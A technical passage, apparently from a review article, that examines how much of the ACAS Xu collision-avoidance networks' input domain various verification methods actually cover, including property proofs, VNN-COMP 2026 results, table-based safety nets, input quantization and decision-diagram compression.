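| 9 | 0.0823 | 0.0414 | 0.00159 | 0.0455 | 0.125 | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 0.408 | 0.389 | 0.00159 | 0.273 | 0.5 | 0.0034% |

Property 4 has no volume because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. An intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by a thousandth of a degree falls outside it. Property 6 would cover 62 percent of the domain if it allowed every heading, but its narrow band for ψ cuts this to 0.05 percent. Its stated precondition extends to 62,000 ft, which is beyond the limit of the domain, and the calculation excludes the part outside.

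These shares give equal weight to every foot of distance and every degree of angle, and a different weighting would change them. For example, the outer ring of distances in property 1 is 8 percent of the range but 15 percent of the area around the ownship. Real encounters also aren't spread evenly over the domain. But under any reasonable weighting, these preconditions still wouldn't cover most of the domain.

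Together, the 2017 proofs cover about one part in 5,200 of the 45 domains. Nearly all of that coverage comes from property 1, which is a weak statement. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, call its meaning strange, because the networks choose an advisory by comparing scores, so the value of a single score on its own is irrelevant. Properties 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10 do restrict which advisory the networks choose, but their proofs cover about one part in 85,000.

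### Property 7 after 2017

Property 7 is the only one of the ten that applies to a network's whole domain. It requires that one of the 45 networks, the one for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 100 seconds, never advise a strong turn. An aircraft with that much time before it loses vertical separation should not need one. The solver timed out on this property, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input domain and the particular network.

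ReluVal finished checking the property in 2018, in 9,240 seconds on a 16-core server, after Reluplex had run for 24 hours without an answer. Wang and colleagues list only the time, not whether the property holds. In 2020, Bak and colleagues showed that it does not. Their verifier, nnenum, took 5,948 seconds (1.7 hours) on a laptop. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, took 804 seconds on the same machine. Marabou did not finish, nor did NNV, an earlier implementation of the method that nnenum uses.

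That method sends the input region through the network one unit at a time. Wherever a ReLU's input can take either sign, nnenum splits the region in two along the surface where the input is zero. Each piece that reaches the output has one fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so the final check is exact apart from rounding. The running time depends on how many patterns occur. Property 9 has 338,600 patterns, and for property 7 nnenum worked through hundreds of millions before it found a violation.

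nnenum stopped once it found a violation, so it did not have to check the rest of the domain. Proving a property over the same domain would have required checking every piece. The result also does not show how common the unwanted strong turns are, since one input is enough to refute the property.

None of the ten properties is therefore a true statement about the whole domain of any network. As a description of these ten results, "verified over the full domain" can be correct in only two senses. For the properties that hold, a solver covered every point in the small region set by the precondition. For property 7, solvers were given the whole domain of one network and found that the network violates the property.

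Later properties for the same networks did not cover much more of the domain. Wang and colleagues added five. The broadest requires COC whenever the intruder is at least 60,000 ft away, in any direction and on any heading, and both aircraft are flying at 360 ft/s or less. It covers about 0.09 percent of one network's domain. ReluVal settled this property in two and a half minutes, while Reluplex failed to settle it in 48 hours.

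The properties cover only small parts of the domain, mainly because whoever writes one must know the right advisory in advance. Solver limits have little to do with it. The right advisory is easy to determine when an intruder is dead ahead or far away, but in between, it depends on fine trade-offs between collision risk and needless alerts, which no short rule captures.

### The same properties in the 2026 competition

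By 2020, nnenum could settle properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, a total of 180 instances, in under ten minutes each. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses these 180 instances and adds properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance, so that the whole set would take less than six hours.

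α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 instances, each proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI model write the program. CORA failed to solve two instances and NeuralSAT three. Property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is one of the 186, so three tools now settle it in under two minutes. The same time limit applied to property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

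Of the 47 violations, 33 are the genuine violations of property 2 from the original list, and two are violations of properties 7 and 8. Most of the remaining 12 must come from the 15 instances that the competition adds to the original 171, which apply properties 2, 3 and 4 to networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. The total therefore doesn't mean that the networks got worse.

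The organizers check every claimed violation by running the network on the input the tool supplies. In 2026 they tightened this check and stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the precondition. They have no comparable check for proofs. A tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, confidence in the 139 proofs rests on agreement between separately developed programs, five of which reached that number.

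ACAS Xu has become an easy benchmark for the best tools. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, takes instances from ACAS Xu and other sets and rewrites the networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

The competition also includes proofs over complete input domains for other networks. Its Cersyve benchmark covers simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety certificate, which marks out a set of states. The tools must show, over the entire bounded state space, that every state in the set meets the safety limits and that the system never leaves the set. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The benchmark's proposers list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that cover only part of the state space. Having five inputs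 does not by itself rule out a proof over the whole domain. Cersyve's requirement makes sense for every state, unlike those in nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties.

### Robustness near one input and everywhere

Local robustness can be checked without specifying the correct advisory, because it only requires the advisory to stay the same within a distance δ of a chosen input. Katz and colleagues tested it on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and for five values of δ.

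| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| 2 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 3 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 4 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| 5 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases. Proofs took much longer for larger values of δ. At point 5, the time rose from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to about four hours for δ = 0.1.

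If each input can change by up to δ in either direction, the region is 2δ wide along each of the five inputs, whose rescaled ranges are about 1. For δ = 0.1, a region that lies entirely within the domain therefore covers about 0.2⁵ of it, or 0.03 percent. For δ = 0.01, the share is about one in 300 million. A single proof at δ = 0.1 covers more of the domain than property 1 does on one network, but covering the whole domain would take more than 3,000 such regions.

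Those 3,000 proofs could not all succeed, even with unlimited computing time. The network has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, and near that boundary a tiny change in the input changes the advisory. A network that passed the test at every point of its domain would have to give the same advisory everywhere. The failures at points 1 and 4 may simply mean that these points lie near a boundary.

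For this reason, a robustness requirement for all inputs has to use the scores. Katz and colleagues define a network as globally robust if any two inputs that differ by at most δ produce scores that differ by at most ε for every advisory. To check this, Reluplex has to analyse two copies of the network together, which for an ACAS Xu network doubles the ReLUs from 300 to 600 and the inputs from five to ten. It also has to search the whole domain. Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks and left larger ones to future work.

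### Measuring how much of a region breaks a property

A verdict of "violated" can mean one bad input or a whole region of them. Verifiers that split the input space can show which it is if they continue after the first violation. Wang and colleagues did this with ReluVal for a few narrow cases. In one, they fixed four inputs and varied only the angle to the intruder, from 0.1 rad on the right to 0.1 rad on the left. The intruder was 400 ft away and flying towards the ownship, and the property required a strong right turn. ReluVal split the interval into about 33,000 pieces. It proved the property for intruders more than 0.0085 rad (about half a degree) to the left, and found violations throughout the other 54 percent of the interval. Most of those violations are probably harmless, because turning right makes little sense when the intruder is on the right. ReluVal most likely located the boundary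 at which the network switches advisories.

An exact count takes much more computation in five dimensions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) instead estimates the violation rate, the share of inputs in a precondition that break the property. On the networks that violate property 2, its method took about four hours per network and gave intervals for the rate with an average width of 2.83 percent.

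In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation by partitioning the input region. Their program samples inputs, uses them to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, and cuts the region into boxes along that estimate. A verifier then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is the lower bound, and adding the undecided boxes gives the upper bound. A poor estimate slows the program but cannot make the bounds wrong.

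They applied this to property 2 on nine networks, with running times between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. For the network with a previous advisory of weak right and a τ of 0, the probability of a violation is between 2.8 and 7.7 percent. For two of the nine networks, the program found no unsafe box. The undecided boxes made up 1.5 to 7.6 percent. An older method that always halves the longest side of a box produced no result for any of the nine networks within two hours.

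Li and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so these percentages give more weight to inputs near its centre than to those at its edges, and are not shares of volume. They also say that property 2 forbids COC from being the best advisory, whereas the original forbids it from being the worst. This may be a wording error, since Wang and colleagues found that the original property holds on one of the two networks without an unsafe box.

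Both studies measure violations of property 2, whose precondition covers 0.02 percent of the domain. To measure errors over a whole domain, researchers need a standard of correctness for every input. The reference table provides one because it contains a score for every advisory at every grid point.

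## Comparing network and table box by box

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used the table as that standard. They considered the ten properties too weak a basis for certification, partly because the properties have no explicit link to the aviation standard. They replaced them with one requirement, that for every input the network may give only advisories that the table gives in the same box. A box is a cell between neighbouring points of the table's grid. Where a box fails this requirement, the system instead uses a stored piece of the table, which they call a safety net.

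### The subset requirement

For a box *l*, decisions f(l) is the set of advisories that f gives at one or more points of *l*, where f is either the network (NN) or the lookup table (LUT). The network passes on *l* if

decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l)

The right-hand side is easy to compute. The table uses the nearest grid point, so the advisories it gives inside a box are exactly those at the corners. The left-hand side involves infinitely many points, so computing it requires a verifier.

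An invented box in three dimensions illustrates the test. The intruder is 6,000 to 7,000 ft away, 0.3 to 0.5 rad to the left of the nose, on a relative heading between −3.0 and −2.8 rad. Suppose the table gives these advisories at the eight corners:

| Distance | Angle to intruder | Heading −3.0 rad | Heading −2.8 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 ft | 0.3 rad | Strong right | Strong right |
| 6,000 ft | 0.5 rad | Strong right | Weak right |
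| 7,000 ft | 0.3 rad | Weak right | Weak right |
| 7,000 ft | 0.5 rad | Weak right | Weak right |

The permitted set is {weak right, strong right}. The network passes if a verifier proves that COC, weak left and strong left do not have the best score anywhere in the box. It fails if COC has the best score at even one point, such as 6,900 ft, 0.48 rad and −2.82 rad. The whole box then goes into the safety net. If the aircraft later reaches that state, the system uses the nearest corner, at 7,000 ft, 0.5 rad and −2.8 rad, and returns weak right.

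A network can pass on a box and still differ from the table there. It may give weak right near a corner where the table gives strong right, because both advisories are in the box's permitted set. Usually this only shifts the boundary between two advisories by a fraction of a box. But if the table gives strong right at a single grid point and weak right at all the points around it, both advisories are permitted in every box that touches that point. A network that gives weak right throughout those boxes then passes on all of them, even though it differs from the table at the grid point.

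Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are guaranteed to be exactly the same as the table's. That holds in boxes whose corners all agree, which they put at 87 percent of the total, but the requirement for the other 13 percent is looser than exact agreement. The tolerance is reasonable because the table's boundaries run in steps halfway between grid points, and a network with continuous scores could hardly reproduce them. A rule that demanded the same advisory at every point would probably fail almost every box on a boundary.

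The requirement also compares only the best advisory for one state and one intruder, not the scores that the system combines in flight.

### A fast tool first, exact solvers for the rest

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the input space along the table's grid and read off the permitted set of each box from its corners.
2. Run DeepPoly, a fast verifier that computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs. It either proves the requirement for a box or leaves the box undecided.
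3. Pass the undecided boxes to Reluplex and Planet, which can settle them exactly but take far longer.
4. Store every box that fails, together with the table's entries for it.

At run time, a check module tests whether the current state lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the safety net supplies the advisory. Otherwise, the network does.

In this design, a false proof is worse than a false alarm. If rounding produces a false alarm, as it did for Reluplex on property 2, the system stores a box unnecessarily but still gives the table's advisory. A false proof would leave the system with no safeguard where the network disagrees with the table.

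### How much of the space the study covered

Damour and colleagues give the number of five-dimensional boxes as 36,784.10⁶. The comma is a French decimal comma, so the number is 36.784 million, not 36.8 billion. It equals 304,000 × 11 × 11. Each 11 matches the number of intervals between the 12 values for each speed in the grid of Boniol and colleagues, and 304,000 is the number of boxes in distance and the two angles. That number probably includes all five previous advisories, because the same grid has 40 × 38 × 38 boxes for each advisory, or 288,800 in total, which is close to 304,000.

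The study checked the 304,000 boxes with τ set to zero, the ownship's speed to 438 ft/s (about 260 knots) and the intruder's to 414 ft/s (about 245 knots). These boxes make up 0.8 percent (one in 121) of those for τ = 0. The slice they cover has zero volume, as with property 4, because each speed takes a single value. With τ at zero, the study also checked only five of the array's 45 networks. Within the slice, though, the comparison covers every distance and angle in the table's range, including all the points between grid points, and none of the proofs of the ten properties covers nearly as much of that range.

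Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying these are the worst case "most of the time", because the decisions are similar if an aircraft flies slower. They offer no proof or measurement to support this, and the argument has several gaps.

It does not mention faster aircraft. The published networks accept speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, and only about 11 percent of the speed combinations in their domain have both aircraft at or below the chosen values. Slower flight can also create a conflict. If the ownship flies at 438 ft/s and an intruder directly behind it flies at 414 ft/s on the same heading, the intruder slowly falls back. If the ownship slows to 200 ft/s, the intruder closes at 214 ft/s. "Most of the time" allows for such exceptions, but a guarantee has to cover them.

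The argument also covers only the table, and it needs to cover the network. Even if the table gave the same advisory at every lower speed, the network takes speed as an input, so its advisory could change. A check module built from this slice would miss any such disagreement.

Boniol and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that speed matters. In the exact encoding that led them to discount τ, the leading digits of both speeds come directly after those of distance and the angles, while τ comes last. By the same reasoning, fixing the speeds discards more than fixing τ does, although the program that chose this order was designed only to keep the encoding small.

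Computing time was probably a practical reason for checking only a slice. The exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours on the slice for each type of network. At the same rate, 121 times as many boxes would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, and boxes with two more dimensions are harder to settle. Damour and colleagues acknowledge that a finished safety net would have to cover all situations.

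### Agreement by distance

Before checking boxes, Damour and colleagues compared several network shapes with the table at its grid points. They trained and tested on the full table and encouraged overfitting because the aim was to copy the table as closely as possible. "Regular50" has layers of 50 units, and the "decreasing" networks start with 128 or 256 units and taper to 16. One network learned only which advisory is best (classification), and the others learned the scores (regression).

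| Network | All distances | Below 20,000 ft | Below 500 ft | Parameters per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape used by Katz and colleagues | 93.2% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 13,305 |
| Regular50 | 95.4% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 15,855 |
| Decreasing128 | 95.8% | 89.2% | 75.6% | 28,229 |
| Decreasing256 | 96.3% | 90.8% | 79.7% | 111,173 |
| Decreasing256, classification | 76.1% | 76.1% | 86.4% | 111,173 |

The 500 ft in the last distance column may be a misprint for 5,000 ft, the distance Damour and colleagues discuss just before it.

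The overall rates overstate how well the networks match the table. Beyond 10,000 ft, the table returns COC in 95 percent of states, so a program that always answered COC would score 95 percent there. Below 5,000 ft, the table returns COC in only 15 percent of states, strong left in 38 percent and strong right in 36 percent. The regression networks do worst in this region, where the scores of the competing advisories are close.

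Jumps in the scores also cause trouble. One appears below 5,000 ft, where costs switch from 0 to 15,000. Another adds 4,000 to the cost of COC when the previous advisory was a turn. This looks like the penalty that Julian and colleagues removed from their training data for the same reason.

Regression works better than classification overall, as Damour and colleagues conclude, but the classification network has the highest agreement at short range, where errors matter most. They tried classification with only one network shape. For the box comparison they chose regular50 and decreasing128, which combine good agreement with few parameters, and kept the older shape for reference.

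### Failed boxes

| Network | Proved by DeepPoly | DeepPoly time | Reluplex and Planet time | Failed boxes | Share of 304,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape used by Katz and colleagues | 77.2% | 14 min | 63 h | 24,057 | 7.9% |
| Regular50 | 78.7% | 15 min | 48 h | 6,912 | 2.3% |
| Decreasing128 | 78.2% | 16 min | 56 h | 1,664 | 0.5% |

DeepPoly took about 3 milliseconds on each box and settled more than three quarters of the boxes. The exact solvers took about 3 seconds on each remaining box. Most of these boxes lie where the system orders a turn, because the scores there are nearly equal and an over-approximation cannot separate them.

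The three networks differ far more in failed boxes than in agreement. Decreasing128 agrees with the table in 95.8 percent of all states, compared with 93.2 percent for the older shape, but has only a fourteenth as many failed boxes. Only the agreement percentages cover all speeds. A slightly misplaced boundary also counts as an error at every grid point it misses, but the box can often still meet the subset requirement.

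### Memory, and an error in the original figures

The memory figures in the 2021 paper contain a mistake that later work has repeated. Damour and colleagues list 102.6 MB for 45 networks with 598,725 parameters in total. At four bytes per parameter, those networks take up 2.4 MB.

| Network | Parameters, 45 networks | Network size as printed | Network size at 4 bytes per parameter | Failed boxes as printed in the table |
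|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape used by Katz and colleagues | 598,725 | 102.6 MB | 2.4 MB | 564 kB |
| Regular50 | 713,475 | 122.4 MB | 2.9 MB | 162 kB |
| Decreasing128 | 1,270,305 | 217.8 MB | 5.1 MB | 39 kB |

Each printed size is 45 times too large, apart from rounding and the choice between decimal and binary megabytes. Someone probably multiplied by the number of networks twice. Pagetti (2023), a co-author, later said in a presentation that the compression went from 4 GB to 3 MB, which fits the corrected figures.

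Christensen and colleagues quote the correct agreement rates for the two newer designs, but they give the sizes as 122 and 218 MB and attribute them to large regression networks. The regular50 networks are actually smaller than the 40 networks in their own horizontal safety net, which take up 3.22 MiB. The error affects whether regular50 meets the 120 MB target that Julian and colleagues set for older avionics. At 122.4 MB it would just exceed the target, but its real size is a small fraction of that.

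The storage figures for the failed boxes are also inconsistent. The text of the 2021 paper gives 974, 4.1 and 4.0 kB for the three designs, while its table gives 564, 162 and 39 kB. The table's figures are right, since they match the number of failed boxes at 24 bytes each. Those 24 bytes hold three coordinates for each of two opposite corners of a box, which leaves no room for the lookup table's scores. Five 16-bit scores at each of eight corners would add up to 80 bytes per box. Regular50 would then need about 3.6 MB in total, still less than either of the other two designs.

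That total combines networks for the whole array with a safety net for one slice. If boxes failed at the same rate at all speeds, regular50 would have about 836,000 failed boxes for τ = 0 alone, and their corner coordinates would take up 33 MB. Boniol and colleagues give a figure of at least 65 MB for networks and safety net together, taken from a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière, another of the co-authors. That figure is for a setting that fixes only one of the table's parameters, so it does not correct the 2021 result, but it suggests that the safety net grows quickly once the speeds can vary.

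### The table as the standard of correctness

Agreement with the table does not guarantee safety, because the table did not prevent every near mid-air collision in the simulations by Julian and colleagues. In one encounter, the network avoided a near mid-air collision by alerting the ownship seven seconds before the table would have. In another, it avoided one by turning the ownship in the opposite direction from the table. If such a state lay in a failed box, the safety net would replace the network's choice with the table's worse one.

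The tables also break some of the rules that engineers wrote for the networks. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables violate property 5 when the previous advisory was a right turn and property 7 when it was a weak turn. Katz and colleagues had tested both properties only for a previous advisory of COC, and the tables satisfy them in that case, so the properties may not suit the other cases. Boniol and colleagues also report violations of properties 1 and 2, but those properties concern scores, which their encoding leaves out, so it is unclear what they tested. They ask whether the ground truth should be the tables or requirements for how aircraft should behave.

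Damour and colleagues reply that the table is part of the standard. Regulators have accepted it, so a manufacturer that replaces it with something smaller has to show that the replacement does the same, but does not have to defend the table again. This is persuasive as an argument about certification. Treating the table as the standard gives every state in its range a required answer, which no list of properties has done. It does not make the table safe, which needs separate evidence. Damour and colleagues acknowledge that a correct copy may not be enough, and they plan simulations that compare the two designs in flight. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up, develops the certification argument further.

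The reply also does not justify everything the requirement allows. The standard table gives one answer for each state, but Damour and colleagues added a rule that accepts any corner's advisory. Along the boundaries between advisories, they therefore cannot appeal to the standard and would have to show separately that the difference is harmless.

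## Checking every point of a finite input grid

Damour and colleagues needed solvers because a network accepts any distance or angle, including values between the table's grid points. If the system first rounds every measurement to a grid point, the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. Jia and Rinard proposed this method for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

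### Rounding before the network

Let f be the trained network and q a function that moves any input x to the nearest point of a finite grid. The aircraft then uses

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

To check a property, a program lists every grid point that some input in the precondition rounds to, runs f on each and tests the output. If all the outputs pass, the property holds for every real-valued input in the precondition, because f_q rounds x to q(x) before running f. If an output fails, some input in the precondition rounds to the corresponding grid point and violates the property. The check is therefore sound and complete. It needs no bounds or splitting, and it works for any kind of network a computer can run.

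The result applies only to f_q. Between grid points, f can violate the property, so an aircraft that fed unrounded measurements into f would have no guarantee that the property holds.

Jia and Rinard round each input separately. Their grid contains every point of the reference table, and at those points the network with rounding, f_q, gives the same output as the original network, f. They can therefore put the rounding step in front of a trained network without retraining it. The step adds about 2 percent to the running time.

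Jia and Rinard could not test the method on the published networks' grid because, according to the developers, regulations prevented the release of the training data. They instead generated a new table with HorizontalCAS, an open-source system in the style of ACAS Xu, and trained their own networks on it. The new grid has 32 distances up to 56,000 ft, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each of the two speeds, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The four speeds are 50, 100, 150 and 200 ft/s, so the grid leaves out any aircraft faster than about 118 knots. Most of the ten properties concern faster aircraft. Jia and Rinard checked only property 9, for which they trained a small and a large network.

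| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 units | 7 of 100 units |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Running the grid points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The network has to be run over the whole grid only once, because a program can store the outputs and test any number of properties against them. Enumeration time is the number of points multiplied by the time to evaluate one point, so it does not depend on how the ReLUs interact. The larger network made ReluVal 275 times slower but only about doubled the time for the full grid. However, enumeration checks only the grid points, while ReluVal covers the unrounded network at every point of the precondition.

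Jia and Rinard also made a small mistake in this experiment by running only the 60 grid points inside the precondition of property 9, when their own definition requires 90. The precondition includes angles down to −0.4 rad, and any angle between −0.4 and −0.393 rad rounds to −0.471 rad. The 30 missing grid points have that angle, which lies outside the precondition. Including them would hardly change the running time, but omitting them could make a false property seem proven. Jia and Rinard report only the running times, not whether the property held.

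The method would scale easily to the full table. At the large network's speed of about a microsecond per point, one processor core could evaluate all 450 million states in the tables used by Boniol and colleagues in less than eight minutes. Damour and colleagues' comparison would take an estimated eight to ten months to cover every speed for τ = 0 alone, although it would also cover the inputs between grid points.

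### Rounding errors in solvers and on board

Enumeration also avoids a problem that rounding causes for solver proofs. A solver usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. These floating-point errors can affect the solver's own calculations, as in the two false alarms that Reluplex raised on property 2. They also affect the network's outputs in use, so even a solver that handles its own rounding perfectly proves a property of the real-number function, not of the network as a computer runs it.

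Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results. They efficiently found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network they had not built for the purpose. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

The order in which numbers are added can change the computed sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A different processor, software library or batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can change the order in which a network adds its numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to exploit such differences. With the same weights, one of these networks classified 98.11 percent of test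 images correctly in some environments and 0.11 percent in others. None of the eight verifiers they tested caught all of the planted behaviour. The eight included DeepPoly, which Damour and colleagues used for the first pass over their boxes.

Those networks were sabotaged, and the risk for ordinary ones looks much smaller. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a program that certifies robustness from a limit on how fast a network's output can change. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice, and found none at the usual sizes. After deliberately altering one network's weights, Murray refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual size. On another altered network, Murray refuted 7.9 percent. Murray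 then built a certifier that adds a bound on the rounding error, so its certificates also hold for the floating-point network if the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but left 750 tasks undecided.

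Enumeration runs the real code, so the outputs it checks already include rounding errors. This requires the code to be deterministic and the check to use the same implementation as the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of it. Jia and Rinard state both conditions, but their experiment used a workstation and processed the inputs in batches, while an aircraft might evaluate one state at a time. Their timings show that enumeration is fast, but the experiment doesn't establish what a particular avionics computer would output.

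Running the check on the actual hardware looks practical. Boniol and colleagues timed the published networks on four small embedded boards. The slowest board averaged 514 microseconds per state, so it would get through 450 million states in just under three days.

### HCAS and VCAS

Christensen and colleagues used enumeration to build safety nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever the network's advisory differed. In use, the system rounds the measured state to the grid before it looks for a stored correction.

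| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Distance, two angles | Relative altitude, two vertical rates, time to closest approach |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
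| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The HCAS grid has the same numbers of distances and angles as Jia and Rinard's but fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s. The coverage figures imply about 7,500 stored corrections for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. Most of the VCAS storage size comes from an inefficient format that uses about 280 bytes per correction. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the system to 20 MiB.

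They chose the network design by training each candidate five times. ReLU units did better than two newer alternatives, and three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units gave the fewest corrections. Training the networks to pick the best advisory, rather than reproduce all the scores, cut the median number of corrections at least tenfold. Damour and colleagues had tested a single classification design and found the reverse overall.

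In this design study, VCAS needed corrections for a much smaller share of its points than HCAS did. Christensen and colleagues suggest that HCAS is harder because its angles have an artificial break at ±180 degrees. In the finished systems, however, VCAS needs corrections for 2.2 percent of its points and HCAS for 0.35 percent. They attribute the improvement in HCAS to keeping the best of five training runs for each network, but they don't explain why the order reversed.

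The finished systems match the table at every grid point. Between grid points, the encounter is rounded to one on the grid, so an aircraft receives the advisory for a slightly different encounter. Checking the grid points does not show that the real encounter calls for the same advisory. The HCAS angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At 40,000 ft, that moves the intruder about 3,100 ft sideways, six times the horizontal separation that defines a near mid-air collision. Beyond 40,000 ft, the grid has only two distances, 48,000 and 56,000 ft. It is much finer close to the ownship, with 25 ft steps below 100 ft.

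Whether rounding inputs to the grid departs from the original system depends on how the original handles states between grid points. Christensen and colleagues write that the original tables interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring grid points. In that case, the rounded system can differ from the original almost anywhere off the grid. Julian and colleagues, and also Boniol and colleagues, instead describe a table that uses the nearest grid point. In that case, a system that applies the same rounding before the network matches the table at every state in its range, and any harm from rounding was already present in the table.

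### The full table as decision diagrams

A program that can visit every state of the table can also look for an exact compression of it, without using a neural network. Boniol and colleagues did this for the five full tables, which have about 90 million states each. They used binary decision diagrams, which compute an answer by testing one bit of the input at a time.

Wherever two branches lead to the same remaining tests, the diagram stores those tests once. Its size also depends on the order in which it tests the variables, and a good order can make it much smaller. For the function (x and y) or (y and z), where each variable is 0 or 1, a diagram that tests y first can stop if y is 0. If y is 1, it only has to check whether x or z is 1. A diagram that tests x first has to test y on both branches.

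For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each variable in a binary code where neighbouring values differ in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this code helps the diagram share branches. Distance and the two angles take six bits each, and the two speeds and τ take four each, for a total of 30 bits. For the table with a previous advisory of strong right, reordering the bits reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

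The compiled diagrams take up 2.7 MB for a previous advisory of COC, 1.8 MB for each weak turn and 2.8 MB for each strong turn. The total is 11.9 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Part of the reduction comes from storing only the best advisory for each state, whereas the tables store a score for every advisory. A plain list of best advisories would need three bits per state, or about 34 MB per table, which is 12 to 19 times the size of the corresponding diagrams.

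Boniol and colleagues compared the generated program with every entry of the tables, so the match covers the code as well as the diagrams. Once the state is on the grid, the program only tests bits, so floating-point errors cannot affect the advisory. On the embedded boards, the program took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

The published networks agree with these tables on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that call for a turn, but their developers almost certainly trained them on a different version. The tables have ten values of τ, while the networks have nine. Boniol and colleagues call their tables certified and cite the European standard of December 2020, three years after the networks became public. The scores had also changed earlier. Julian and colleagues report that their original table interrupted turns with COC too often, so its values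 were updated before they trained the array of networks.

Another possible cause is the penalty on COC that Julian and colleagues removed from the training data and added back after the network had run. If the published networks were trained in the same way, comparing their raw outputs with the full table would make them look worse than they are. But the penalty applies only when the previous advisory was a turn, and the lowest agreement, 57 percent, appears to belong to the network whose previous advisory is COC, so the penalty cannot explain that result. The figures show that the old networks cannot be used in place of these newer tables, but they provide little evidence of how accurately a network trained on those tables could reproduce them.

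### Which properties the table breaks

The diagrams also make it easy to check the ten properties on the table itself. A program combines three conditions: the state meets the precondition, the table gives a certain advisory there, and the property forbids that advisory. If no state meets all three, the property holds at every grid point in the precondition. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables satisfy properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 for every previous advisory, and property 8 for weak left, the only previous advisory it applies to. They report violations of the other four.

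| Property | Previous advisories for which the table reportedly breaks it | Networks first tested | Result for those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC, strong left, strong right | All 45 | Proved on 41, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | COC, strong left, strong right | The 36 with a previous turn | Violated on 33, holds on 3 |
| 5 | Weak right, strong right | COC, τ = 0 | Proved |
| 7 | Weak left, weak right | COC, τ = 100 s | Violated |

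Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties verified on the networks do not hold for the tables, but the comparison does not support this for properties 5 and 7. The tables satisfy property 5 in the one case that Reluplex proved for the network. In the other cases, a table that advised continuing an earlier right turn at the weaker rate would violate the property, but that advice would not be clearly wrong.

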